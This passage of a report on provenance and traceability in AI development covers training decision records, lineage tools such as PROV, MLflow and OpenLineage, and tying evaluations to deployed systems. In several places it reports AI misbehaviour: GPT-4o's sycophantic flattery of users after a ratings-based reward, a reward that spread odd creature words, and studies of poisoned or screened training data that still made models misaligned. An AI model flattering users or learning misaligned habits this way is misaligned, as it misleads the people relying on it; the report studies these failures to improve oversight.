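This lets an auditor trace each property to its evidence, which ordinary experiment-logging tools do not. But in the published sample code, the specification lists only the properties. The threshold, an accuracy above 0.85, appears later, in the code that loads the result and writes the report. A team could therefore look at its score and then choose a threshold just below it. Freezing thresholds in a baseline before testing would prevent this. Maffey and colleagues presented an early version that practitioners had yet to evaluate.

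Integrated Data-Driven and Model-Based Systems Engineering (IDDMBSE) keeps the *satisfy* link but attaches a measurement to it. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the method in *IDDMBSE* on a team of three ground robots. They break the team's requirements into a mission for each robot and add a *satisfy* link between the mission and the robot's entry in the engineering model. They write each mission as a logical formula about reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. After the robots move, software computes a score for each robot that is positive only if the robot met its formula, and writes the score back into the engineering model. Robots 1 and 3 scored 0.199 and 0.999. Anyone looking at Robot 2's entry can see that it narrowly failed, with a score of −0.04.

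A *satisfy* link with a score is much better than a claim without one. But the link points to the whole robot, so it can't show which component failed. A mathematical optimiser planned the routes in this example, so the result provides little evidence about trained networks.

Another demonstration by Baras and colleagues uses a neural network to detect obstacles. They use a statistical method called conformal prediction to enlarge the box around each detected object until it should cover the object with a chosen probability, such as 95%. That probability is a requirement on measured performance. It is reliable only if the calibration data come from situations the robot will meet, so the team also needs a requirement on data.

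Aviation regulators face the same gap, because critical flight software is usually certified by tracing its code to requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative called learning assurance in its 2024 guidance. Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate, derive data requirements from those conditions, and show that the data are complete and representative. They document how they trained the model, test it on separate data, and test it again in the form that will run on the aircraft, since the conversion can change its behaviour. The guidance covers models that finish learning before they enter service.

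Learning assurance involves justifying the development process as well as the result, so it requires more of the digital thread than reporting a test score does. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a process standard for it, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

### What frontier developers publish

Some frontier AI developers publish requirements for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's constitution does the same for its Claude models and explains many of the reasons for that behavior. Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches them.

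The behaviour documents resemble the success statements that Fazzini and Herber recommend. People can use these documents to judge an answer, but somebody still has to turn them into tests. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI says it had no deployment evaluation tracking it when the GPT-4o update launched. An outsider who read only the Model Spec might have assumed that OpenAI was testing for the problem.

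Capability thresholds are more clearly linked to the decisions that follow. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had already responded to preliminary evidence by requiring staff to run Astra in higher-security research environments.

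OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The public record thus links a written threshold to evidence, and that evidence to a dated effect on training. It shows a change in where and how much OpenAI trained Astra, but does not cover the rewards or data used.

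OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is building towards full safety cases, and it is still working on a framework. For now, the most detailed public links between a behaviour and a particular training choice come from accounts of mistakes.

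### Recording a training decision

A training decision record is a short entry, written when the decision is made, that gives the options, the evidence seen, who or what made the decision, the time, and the rule applied. The rule might be a numerical threshold or a manager's discretion. The evidence seen includes only results that reached the decision-maker. Delivery platforms can log approvals automatically, but an approval alone does not show the reason for it.

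Rejected options are easy to leave out of the record because nobody uses them. When Baras and colleagues chose sensors for a robot, they started with 8,192 possible combinations, cut them to 92 by calculation and simulated 7. If they had recorded only their final choice, an auditor couldn't tell whether they had considered thousands of alternatives or none.

The GPT-4o update is a good test of these fields because OpenAI published an unusually frank account of it. OpenAI typically tests training adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers.

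The combined model did well in offline evaluations, and most signs from a trial with a small number of users were positive. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to its first account of the episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account fills in the launch decision like this:

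| Field | In OpenAI's account | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Launch the update or withhold it | Whether anyone considered launching without the new reward |
| Evidence seen | Good evaluations, a positive user trial, some testers' unease | The scores and the number of uneasy testers |
| Who decided | "We" | A person, role or committee |
| When | Rollout began on 24 April 2025 | The date of the decision |
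| Rule | Safety evaluations could block a launch | How to weigh testers' impressions against good scores |

OpenAI may hold the missing details internally. It had kept enough to list the changes in the update, recover the testers' warning and restore the previous version of the model. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, so they changed its instructions that night and began the rollback on Monday.

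The records contained no sycophancy score because nobody had measured sycophancy before launch, and testing each change separately had not shown how the changes would interact. OpenAI therefore offered only an "early assessment" that the changes may each have contributed to the sycophancy. Its account also gives much more detail about the launch than about the training. To trace the behaviour to a decision, an auditor would need to know the weight of the thumbs-up reward, who set it and what alternatives they tried, but the account includes none of this.

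A decision record would have required somebody to write down why the testers' unease didn't justify a delay. That might have been uncomfortable enough to prompt another look, though it would not have created the missing test. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and changed the rule, committing to block launches over issues such as deception or personality even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

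### Finding the reward behind the goblins

OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about the goblins than about GPT-4o, because staff could compare the rewards for outputs with and without creature words. They needed the outputs and scores, or a way to reproduce them, to make that comparison. For GPT-4o, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, which is much harder to isolate than a single reward.

Establishing how the habit had spread was harder. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style favours some answers that mention goblins, so the model produces more such answers. Developers then use the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the habit. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and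 filtered creature words out of the training data.

A word search works only once somebody knows which words to look for. If each fine-tuning example had been linked to the model that wrote it and the rewards used to train that model, staff could have started pulling out every example that traced back to the Nerdy reward, including those that mentioned pigeons, before anyone had noticed the pigeons. They would still have had to judge which examples were harmful.

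Neither the Nerdy reward nor the GPT-4o update would have seemed an obvious candidate for careful record-keeping. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Developers should therefore choose what to record by the type of change, not by how important it seems. A sensible minimum would be to record any change to a reward, its weight, a dataset or a release threshold that goes into a model intended for users. Experiments that never reach such a model could have a less detailed automatic log, to keep the number of records manageable.

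### When AI agents make the decisions

AI agents now do much of the work in which these choices arise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

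In September, OpenAI reported that although its agents completed some tasks, people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

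Many training decisions are too small to count as priorities. If an agent monitoring a run sees the error rate jump, it might restart from an earlier checkpoint, skip some data or leave the run alone, depending on its permissions. Any of these could change the finished model. An agent can also influence a decision that a person formally makes. If it tries twenty reward settings and presents the best three, the researcher chooses one without seeing the other seventeen. The record should list all twenty settings and show whether the agent or the researcher rejected each unused one.

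For an agent, the "who or what decided" field should identify the AI model's version as well as the product name, along with the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and the person who gave it the task. The record should include the agent's inputs and actions as well as its explanation, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice afterwards.

AI development will produce a lot to record. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People can't write up all that work by hand, so agents will probably maintain much of the thread. OpenAI already used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain.

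This would address the main weakness of threads in engineering, which is that people find links tedious to maintain, but it would add a new source of error. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* that mistakes in links made by AI can go unnoticed without enough human oversight. They give the example of a tool that links a requirement for data encryption to unrelated logging functions. In a report, that link would look the same as a correct one, and the count of linked requirements would rise. A developer that lets agents maintain its thread needs people to open a sample of the links and check that they connect the right items.

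## Recording the data and training runs behind a model

A decision record explains why a developer chose a dataset or a reward. The thread also has to show which files went into training, what the code did to them and which checkpoint came out. Software can log most of this automatically, but only as it happens. Programmers who lose the build log for an ordinary program can often rebuild the program and get the same file. But training an AI model twice gives different weights, so nobody can reconstruct the record of a training run afterwards, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026).

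### From web page to checkpoint

A developer who trains a language model on web pages and scientific papers should first record the state of each source on the day of collection, because a page's owner can edit it without changing its address. The developer should keep a copy, or at least the date and a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a vendor may change how it cleans its data, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, while every version number on the developer's side stays the same. Even the setting for how often to retry a failed download can affect what ends up in the dataset.

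The developer then filters the material and decides how much of each kind to use. The record needs to include these rules as well as the source material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI whose pool of cleaned pretraining text holds 9 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The mix prepared for training holds about 6 trillion, and a mix can repeat some of the text in its pool. Two developers could therefore start from the same pool and train on quite different text. People often do this work with one-off commands. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) notes that these commands often get lost, so later attempts to repeat the work give slightly different data.

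Once the mix is final, the developer saves a snapshot, a copy that nobody changes afterwards, along with its content hash. Datasets can contain other datasets, so correcting one may create new versions of several. *From Data to Decision* (Li, Bolo and colleagues, 2025) presents Deriva-ML, a research platform that automatically raises the version numbers of the datasets that contain the changed one.

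For each training run, the developer records the exact revision of the code and whether anyone had changed it without saving the changes to the shared repository. The developer also records the settings, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The record includes the random seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generators, because they can determine the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the examples. If a behaviour appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before, an auditor who can reconstruct that order can list the examples the model saw in between.

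Hardware versions are worth recording because a new driver for the graphics chips can change their arithmetic, and small differences grow over millions of training steps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) records four identical machines with eight Nvidia B300 chips each, the driver version (590.48.01), and that the code had no unsaved changes. At the end of the run, the developer saves the checkpoint with its own content hash and links it to everything above.

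### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a general vocabulary for such records called PROV. PROV is short for provenance, the record of how something came to exist. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, with some fixed aspects. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work.

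PROV connects these types with named relations. For a training run that an AI agent launched, the record might contain:

- *used*, from the run to the dataset snapshot, the code and the settings file
- *wasGeneratedBy*, from the checkpoint to the run
- *wasDerivedFrom*, from the checkpoint to the dataset
- *wasAssociatedWith*, from the run to the AI agent
- *actedOnBehalfOf*, from the AI agent to the researcher who gave it the task

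The last relation is useful where AI agents do much of the research, because under PROV the person who delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. PROV can also record the plan an agent was following, such as its instructions. The plan is an entity, so PROV can record its history too.

An entity's "fixed aspects" matter for AI because developers keep changing their models. Moreau and Missier explain that a car in Boston and the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge can be two entities. Similarly, each checkpoint is a separate entity, and a product name like ChatGPT covers a long series of them. Moreau and Missier acknowledge that it is hard to describe precisely where something came from if it keeps changing, such as a weather report whose data are different each day.

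### What MLflow, DVC and OpenLineage record

Developers already use tools that record some of the information this vocabulary describes. MLflow records training runs with their settings and results. For each dataset in a run, it stores a name, a source, a label such as "training" or "validation", and a hash, which it calls a digest. It also gives each checkpoint its own identifier, with links to the datasets and results.

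The digest can mislead an auditor because two different datasets can have the same one. MLflow normally computes it from the data. But if a dataset is too large or too restricted to copy, developers can log only its metadata, and the digest then covers just the name, source and column structure. If the owner replaces the data at the same address and keeps the same columns, the digest doesn't change. For large evaluation datasets, MLflow hashes only a sample of the rows, so a change in the other rows might not change the digest.

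DVC (Data Version Control) divides the work into stages and keeps a lock file that lists each stage's command, its parameter values and a content hash of each declared input and output. An auditor can hash the stored files again and compare the results with the lock file. However, the lock file doesn't cover undeclared inputs. If a cleaning script also reads a list of blocked websites that nobody declared, editing the list will change the output, and the lock file won't record the cause.

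*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) criticises MLflow, DVC and similar tools because they were not built to record preprocessing steps or the choice of features (the variables a model uses). This seems too harsh on DVC, whose documentation includes an example stage called "preprocess", with a cleaning command and a threshold. DVC can show that somebody raised the threshold from 5 to 10, but the reason would have to go in a decision record.

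OpenLineage is a standard that data-processing tools use to report their work as it happens. OpenLineage's *Object Model* lists three core types, which are datasets, jobs and runs. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a script, and a run is one execution of it. Tools send an event when a run starts and another when it finishes, and software combines the events into a lineage graph.

By default, that software assumes that every input to a job feeds every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D. If A feeds only C and B feeds only D, the graph still shows four links, two of them false. Their experimental remedy lets tools state the real links. According to the OpenLineage documentation, software should stop assuming the other links once a tool has stated the real ones.

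These records mostly omit the people involved. OpenLineage has no agent among its core types, and DVC's lock file has no field for who ran the command, so an auditor would have to look for names in the code history or the access logs.

Combining records from several tools is also difficult because the vast majority of machine learning frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats, according to Padovani and colleagues. Their library, yProv4ML, offers logging commands similar to MLflow's but saves the results as PROV files. MLflow2PROV builds PROV graphs from existing MLflow records and code histories. A common format matters partly because auditors need more than parameters and results. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that a record of scientific research also has to show the relationships between inputs, transformations, models and outputs.

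### A faulty dataset and its descendants

These relationships matter most when somebody discovers a fault. Take an invented group of models:

| Step | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Datasets D1 and D2 | Base model B |
| Fine-tuning | B and dataset D3 | Model F |
| Fine-tuning | B and dataset D5 | Model A |
| Distillation | F and prompts D4 | Model S |
| Merging | S and A | Model M |
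| Compression | M | Model Q |

In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another, so S learns from F's answers to the prompts. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, without further training. S and A can be merged only if they have the same internal layout. Compression here means storing the weights less precisely so that the model runs faster. Q is the only model that customers use.

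Suppose D2 turns out to be full of wrong drug doses. A search forward from D2 finds B, then F and A, then S, M and Q, so all six models are affected. But if nobody recorded the links from F to S and from A to M, the search finds only B, F and A, and misses the model that customers use.

If only one of those links had been missing, the search would have missed fewer models. Without the link from A to M, the search still finds all six models, because it reaches M through S. Without the link from F to S, it misses S but still reaches M and Q through A.

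A search backward from Q would be more misleading, because the result looks complete. With both links missing, it finds only M, S and D4, although Q has ten ancestors. D2 isn't on the list, so Q appears clean. However, an auditor who knows how the developer made each model could tell that this record is impossible. M came from a merge, which needs at least two parents, and S came from distillation, which needs a model to imitate. Software could run this check if the record states the type of each step. The check couldn't detect a missing pretraining dataset, because a base model can have any number of those.

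False links cause the opposite problem. Suppose a single job prepares both D2 and D5, and a fault in its input data affects only D5. Only models A, M and Q are at risk, but under OpenLineage's default assumption, the search would also flag B, F and S. Staff who keep investigating models that turn out to be fine will probably start to ignore the warnings.

### Many parents and many owners

Cesarano and Monperrus define an artefact as traceable if people can both list and verify all of its ancestors and descendants. They conclude that current experiment trackers, model registries and serving software capture only part of the lineage graph.

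They explain the difficulty partly by contrasting AI with ordinary software, where they say each derivation has a single parent. This is overstated, because programmers usually build a program from many source files. Their stronger contrast is that anyone with the source files can check a link by repeating an ordinary build, but nobody can check a training run this way. Some AI models do have several parents. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the developers did two training runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens, and merged the results.

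Lineage also crosses organisations. One company might publish B, a university might turn it into F, a hobbyist might make A, and another company might produce S, M and Q. Even if each kept perfect records of its own work, the graph would still be missing a link if the last company didn't record exactly which copy of A it downloaded. Recording the name is not enough, because a name like "Llama-3 70B" is a nominal identifier, which people keep by convention and which can stay the same while the model changes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that users often call a compressed model by the original's name, although compression can change its answers.

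They also want the graph to include release thresholds and other policy decisions. Suppose a developer compresses M in two ways and requires a score of at least 90% on a safety test before release. Q scores 91% and a cheaper version scores 89%. If a manager lowers the threshold to 88%, the company can release the cheaper version without changing any dataset or training setting. An auditor couldn't tell from a graph of data and checkpoints alone why customers now have a different model. If the graph included the threshold, an auditor could also trace a test later found to be flawed to every release that relied on it.

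Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects to show how much software an AI system depends on. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies on other packages. Following the dependencies of those packages in turn gives 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For each line in the 48 projects, nearly four more come from packages that the operator did not choose directly.

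The stack is an illustration, not a typical company's system. Cesarano and Monperrus used a language model to suggest candidates, then kept only those with documented production use. The count leaves out some indirect dependencies, so the real total is probably larger. It covers software dependencies, not the lineage of datasets and models, so it shows how many components a complete run record might have to identify but not how many lineage links are missing.

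The clearest example of missing links is LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. The Observatory recommended deprecating models trained on it and, where feasible, ending their distribution.

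Following this advice would have required a list of the models descended from the dataset, including those that other people had derived from Stable Diffusion. Nobody could produce one; according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to the models made from it. The list would only have needed to show ancestry, because the recommendation applied to models trained on LAION-5B whether or not the illegal images had affected their behaviour.

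### Why an inventory is not a graph

A bill of materials lists the parts in a product. Software companies supply these lists so that customers can check for components with known flaws or awkward licences. Two common formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, now cover AI.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX. The group considered 103 possible fields. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added 36 by the paper's count, though the paper also lists 20 for models and 18 for datasets, which add up to 38. The model fields cover identifiers, versions, licences, architecture, training data and settings, evaluation results, limitations and safety. The dataset fields cover origin, collection, size, preprocessing, intended use, bias, sensitive data and anonymisation.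 The group put wide adoption ahead of completeness and made only five model fields and six dataset fields compulsory, so a valid file can leave out most of what an auditor wants.

CycloneDX records much of the same information as SPDX by attaching a model card to a component, with fields for the model's architecture, datasets, performance and limitations. Rajbahadur and colleagues find that organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing security flaws automatically.

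Cesarano and Monperrus object that bills of materials describe individual artefacts without connecting them. People often use them that way, but an SPDX file can link a model to its datasets, because the format's AI fields work with the relationships in the wider standard. The owners of the six invented models could publish six SPDX files that together made up the whole graph. They would have to identify each model consistently, preferably by content hash. If the file for S lists its teacher as "F, version 2" and the university has used that name for three different checkpoints, nobody can tell which one S was trained to imitate.

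The files also tend not to reach the people who need to trace a faulty dataset. A supplier gives a bill of materials to its customers, who can look up what is in the product. Someone who discovers that D2 is faulty needs to find the models trained on it, but the owner of D2 doesn't automatically receive a file from everyone who trained on it. Somebody would have to collect the files from every company and search them together, which nobody could do for LAION-5B.

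Rajbahadur and colleagues tested their format by comparing it with regulations, interviewing ten practitioners and trying it at a multinational company, where it covered the ethical and legal checklists and could generate parts of model cards. These results suggest that the fields are useful for compliance, but provide less evidence that anyone can use the files to trace a fault.

### How complete the published records are

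Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study which found that provenance information on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, was widely incomplete and that developers rarely signed it. A developer who starts from one of those models may be unable to identify the earlier models it was built from, even if the developer keeps careful records.

Padovani and colleagues say people neglect provenance because collecting it can slow training, setting up the tools takes work, and the benefits may not be immediate or obvious. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* adds that a large project can generate terabytes of logs and dataset versions, some of which contain confidential techniques. Another problem, familiar from engineering, is that the person who keeps the record is often not the one who needs it later.

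Even very open projects can have incomplete records. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* acknowledges that its experiment records vary in which configurations, logs and environment details the team kept, and describes the coverage for each experiment. This is good practice because an auditor can plan around a declared gap, but might mistake an undeclared one for evidence that nothing happened.

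Some of the fullest public records of language-model training come from Olmo 3 and Marin. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the training data, the larger pools they drew it from, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore examine each stage of development without asking the developer for access.

Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, this comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days. Post-training took nine days, and the team ran each of its stages several times with different settings. The $2.75 million excludes the research behind the method and the later Olmo 3.1 models. It also covers only computing, so it doesn't show how much the record-keeping added.

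Marin, a project at Stanford University, aims to publish the research process as well as the finished model. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) lists code, datasets, data methods, experiments, settings and training logs among what the project shares. Marin also records failed experiments, so an auditor can see how many attempts came before a successful run.

Each Marin experiment has a public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where researchers post results and explain how their thinking has changed. Under the project's guidelines, researchers put the page's number in the name of the experiment's code file, so anyone who finds the code can also find the discussion. The discussion may serve as a decision record if the researchers wrote down their reasons before they saw the results.

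In 2026 the project went further and published a prediction of a model's loss before training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for the model, which has 129 billion parameters, and that the finished model's loss was lower. Because the prediction was public, nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the result.

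Keeping an open record doesn't seem to require a large staff. On most days a single person kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter training run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). But openness is the purpose of both Marin and Olmo 3, so their staff have a reason to keep good records that a commercial developer may lack. Commercial models can also be trained on much more data. The comparison table in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 6 trillion training tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model and 36 trillion for a Qwen 3 model of about the same size. The two projects show that a detailed public record is technically possible, but they don't show how many companies would be willing to keep one.

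### What the data did to the model

Even a perfect record of the training data doesn't show how the data affected the model. PROV distinguishes between using something and deriving from it. In Moreau and Missier's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Painting used the paint, but people wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from it. Likewise, a training run can use a dataset that has no noticeable effect on a particular behaviour.

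In the invented example, the search from D2 finds six models that could have learned the wrong drug doses, but it can't show which of them did. D3 may have corrected the doses in F, or the prompts in D4 may never have mentioned medicine. Testing Q would show whether it gives wrong doses, but if it does, the error might have come from D1.

Inspecting training data doesn't reliably show how it will affect a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that the harm a dataset does can depend on the other data that developers combine with it.

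Data attribution tries to estimate the effects directly. Let *f*(*D*) be some measure of a model trained on data *D*, such as how often it gives a wrong dose. The effect of an example *z* is then

*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *z*)

A developer could measure this by training the model again without *z*, but for a model like Olmo 3 that could cost millions of dollars. One new run might not be enough, because even two runs on the same data differ. Attribution methods therefore estimate the effect from the trained model and sometimes its earlier checkpoints. They can give investigators a ranked list of examples to examine first.

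A low score doesn't mean that a document played no part in an error. If two documents in D2 contain the same wrong dose, removing both would fix the error but removing only one may change nothing, so each would get a low score. A matching passage in the training data is even weaker evidence. Ettinger and colleagues say that people can trace Olmo 3's chains of reasoning back to the training data, but a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and a match doesn't show which of them the model learned it from.

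Attribution also depends on good records, because nobody can estimate the effect of an example that the developer didn't keep. Provenance tools don't necessarily estimate these effects themselves. *yProv4ML* (2025), for example, mentions the contribution of each training sample only as something that future versions might record. When an auditor already suspects a particular dataset, a small experiment may be more convincing than a ranking. The developer could train several small models with D2 and several without it, then compare their answers about drug doses. The same data might still affect a large model differently.

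## Tying evaluation results to the system that is deployed

An auditor can use records of data and training runs to identify a checkpoint, but users get a product that adds instructions, tools and filters to the model. A developer who releases that product is claiming that it is the same system that passed the tests, and that the results were good enough to justify the release.

In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) examined whether release records can support this claim. The work began with an AI system whose release gate could block a candidate that failed its tests. One build had fourteen test records, and the field for identifying the tested system was empty in all of them. The only other identifier was for the slot the system ran in, which two different releases shared, so nobody could tell from the records which system had passed the gate. The cause was a wiring error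 that none of the release process's own checks had caught. The team repaired it within a week.

### Why a checkpoint does not fix behaviour

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of scaffolding, the software that presents a task to a model and manages what it remembers. With the standard scaffolding, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other version also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding and 98.6% with the other version. At low effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard scaffolding and 98.0% with the other.

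OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard scaffolding and 38.3% with the same two features turned on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the higher score is more realistic because ChatGPT and Codex use those features. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher number, but it is right about its own products. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard scaffolding, because it can then compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels.

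The effect of scaffolding varies by model, so developers can't measure it once and apply the same correction to every model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a 2026 paper, reports that the same scaffold raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged.

A product can also get worse when its model's weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, and it had added an instruction to keep answers short. A bug had also made the tool discard earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic had tested the instruction for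 several weeks without seeing a decline, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

### The parts and how they depend on each other

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, include in a system's configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour under test. For most products, that means:

- the checkpoint, including any compression or added weights
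- the instructions and prompt templates
- the tools, and the descriptions of them that the model sees
- the documents and search index that the system retrieves from
- the filters that block, rewrite or redirect answers
- runtime settings, such as reasoning effort and randomness
- the serving software, the hardware and the rules that route each request to a model

Routing is easy to forget. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an operator can send users to a different model version by editing a traffic rule, without changing any model file.

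Some parts of an AI system work only with particular versions of other parts, although no manifest lists the dependency. An adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen base model. If an operator loads the adapter onto a different version of the base, nobody knows how the result will behave.

Search indexes have a similar weakness. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the index stores these lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. If the team updates the embedding model but doesn't rebuild the index, the questions and the passages have numbers from different models, so the search returns less relevant passages. The system reports no error, and the main model answers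 from those passages.

Prompts can depend on the format of an earlier answer, such as having a customer's account number on the first line. If a new model opens with a polite sentence instead, the next step may read the wrong text. In all these cases, every part can have a correct version number even though nobody has tested the combination.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole system that would fix the version of every part and state which adapter belongs with which base model, which index with which embedding model, and which prompt with which output format. Software could then reject a mismatched set. Fixing versions is harder when one of the parts belongs to another company. A team that uses a model over the internet can record the version it wants, but it usually can't keep a copy of the weights or make the provider continue to serve them.

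### How version 3 can change and stay version 3

For example, a bank's record for version 3 of its customer service agent might contain the name of a model, a list of tools and the address of an instruction file. The agent passes its tests on Monday. On Wednesday somebody edits the file to raise the amount the agent may refund without asking a person from £50 to £500. The file's address is the same, so the agent is still version 3, and anyone who reads Monday's report will wrongly think it describes the agent that customers are now using.

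"Version 3" is a nominal identifier. If the record had held a content hash of the instruction file, Wednesday's hash would have differed from Monday's. To cover the whole configuration, the bank could hash each part, list the hashes in a manifest and hash the manifest:

*H* = hash(*h*<sub>model</sub>, *h*<sub>instructions</sub>, *h*<sub>tools</sub>, *h*<sub>retrieval</sub>, *h*<sub>settings</sub>)

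A change to any listed part changes *H*.

Ristea and Mavroudis state the problem more formally. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that the name *i* reaches in context *c*, where the context includes the time, the user and the region. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A claim about a system is "bound" if the system's name is stable over the contexts where people rely on the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. The bank's test result becomes unbound on Wednesday. The edited agent might still pass every test, but nobody can infer that from Monday's report.

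This problem can occur on commercial platforms. Azarang found that Google's Vertex AI keeps fixed revisions of each agent, but some fields hold storage addresses, so a revision can preserve a file's location without its contents. Anthropic's platform numbers agent versions sequentially from 1. An agent can use skills, such as one for spreadsheets, and according to Anthropic the version of a skill "defaults to latest if omitted". If the platform looks up "latest" again for each session, two sessions with the same agent version could use different versions of the same skill. Developers can avoid this by specifying the skill's version.

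Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes numbered versions with movable labels such as "production". To undo a bad release, a team only has to point the label back at an earlier version. But if a test report names only "production", a reader also needs to know which version the label pointed to when the test was run.

Any change to the manifest changes the hash, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or raises the refund limit, so somebody still has to judge which changes matter. The hash also covers only what is in the manifest. If the bank includes its refund tool's description but not the service behind it, *H* stays the same when another team changes that service.

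### Four conditions for a justifiable release

Azarang calls a release justifiable if it meets four conditions:

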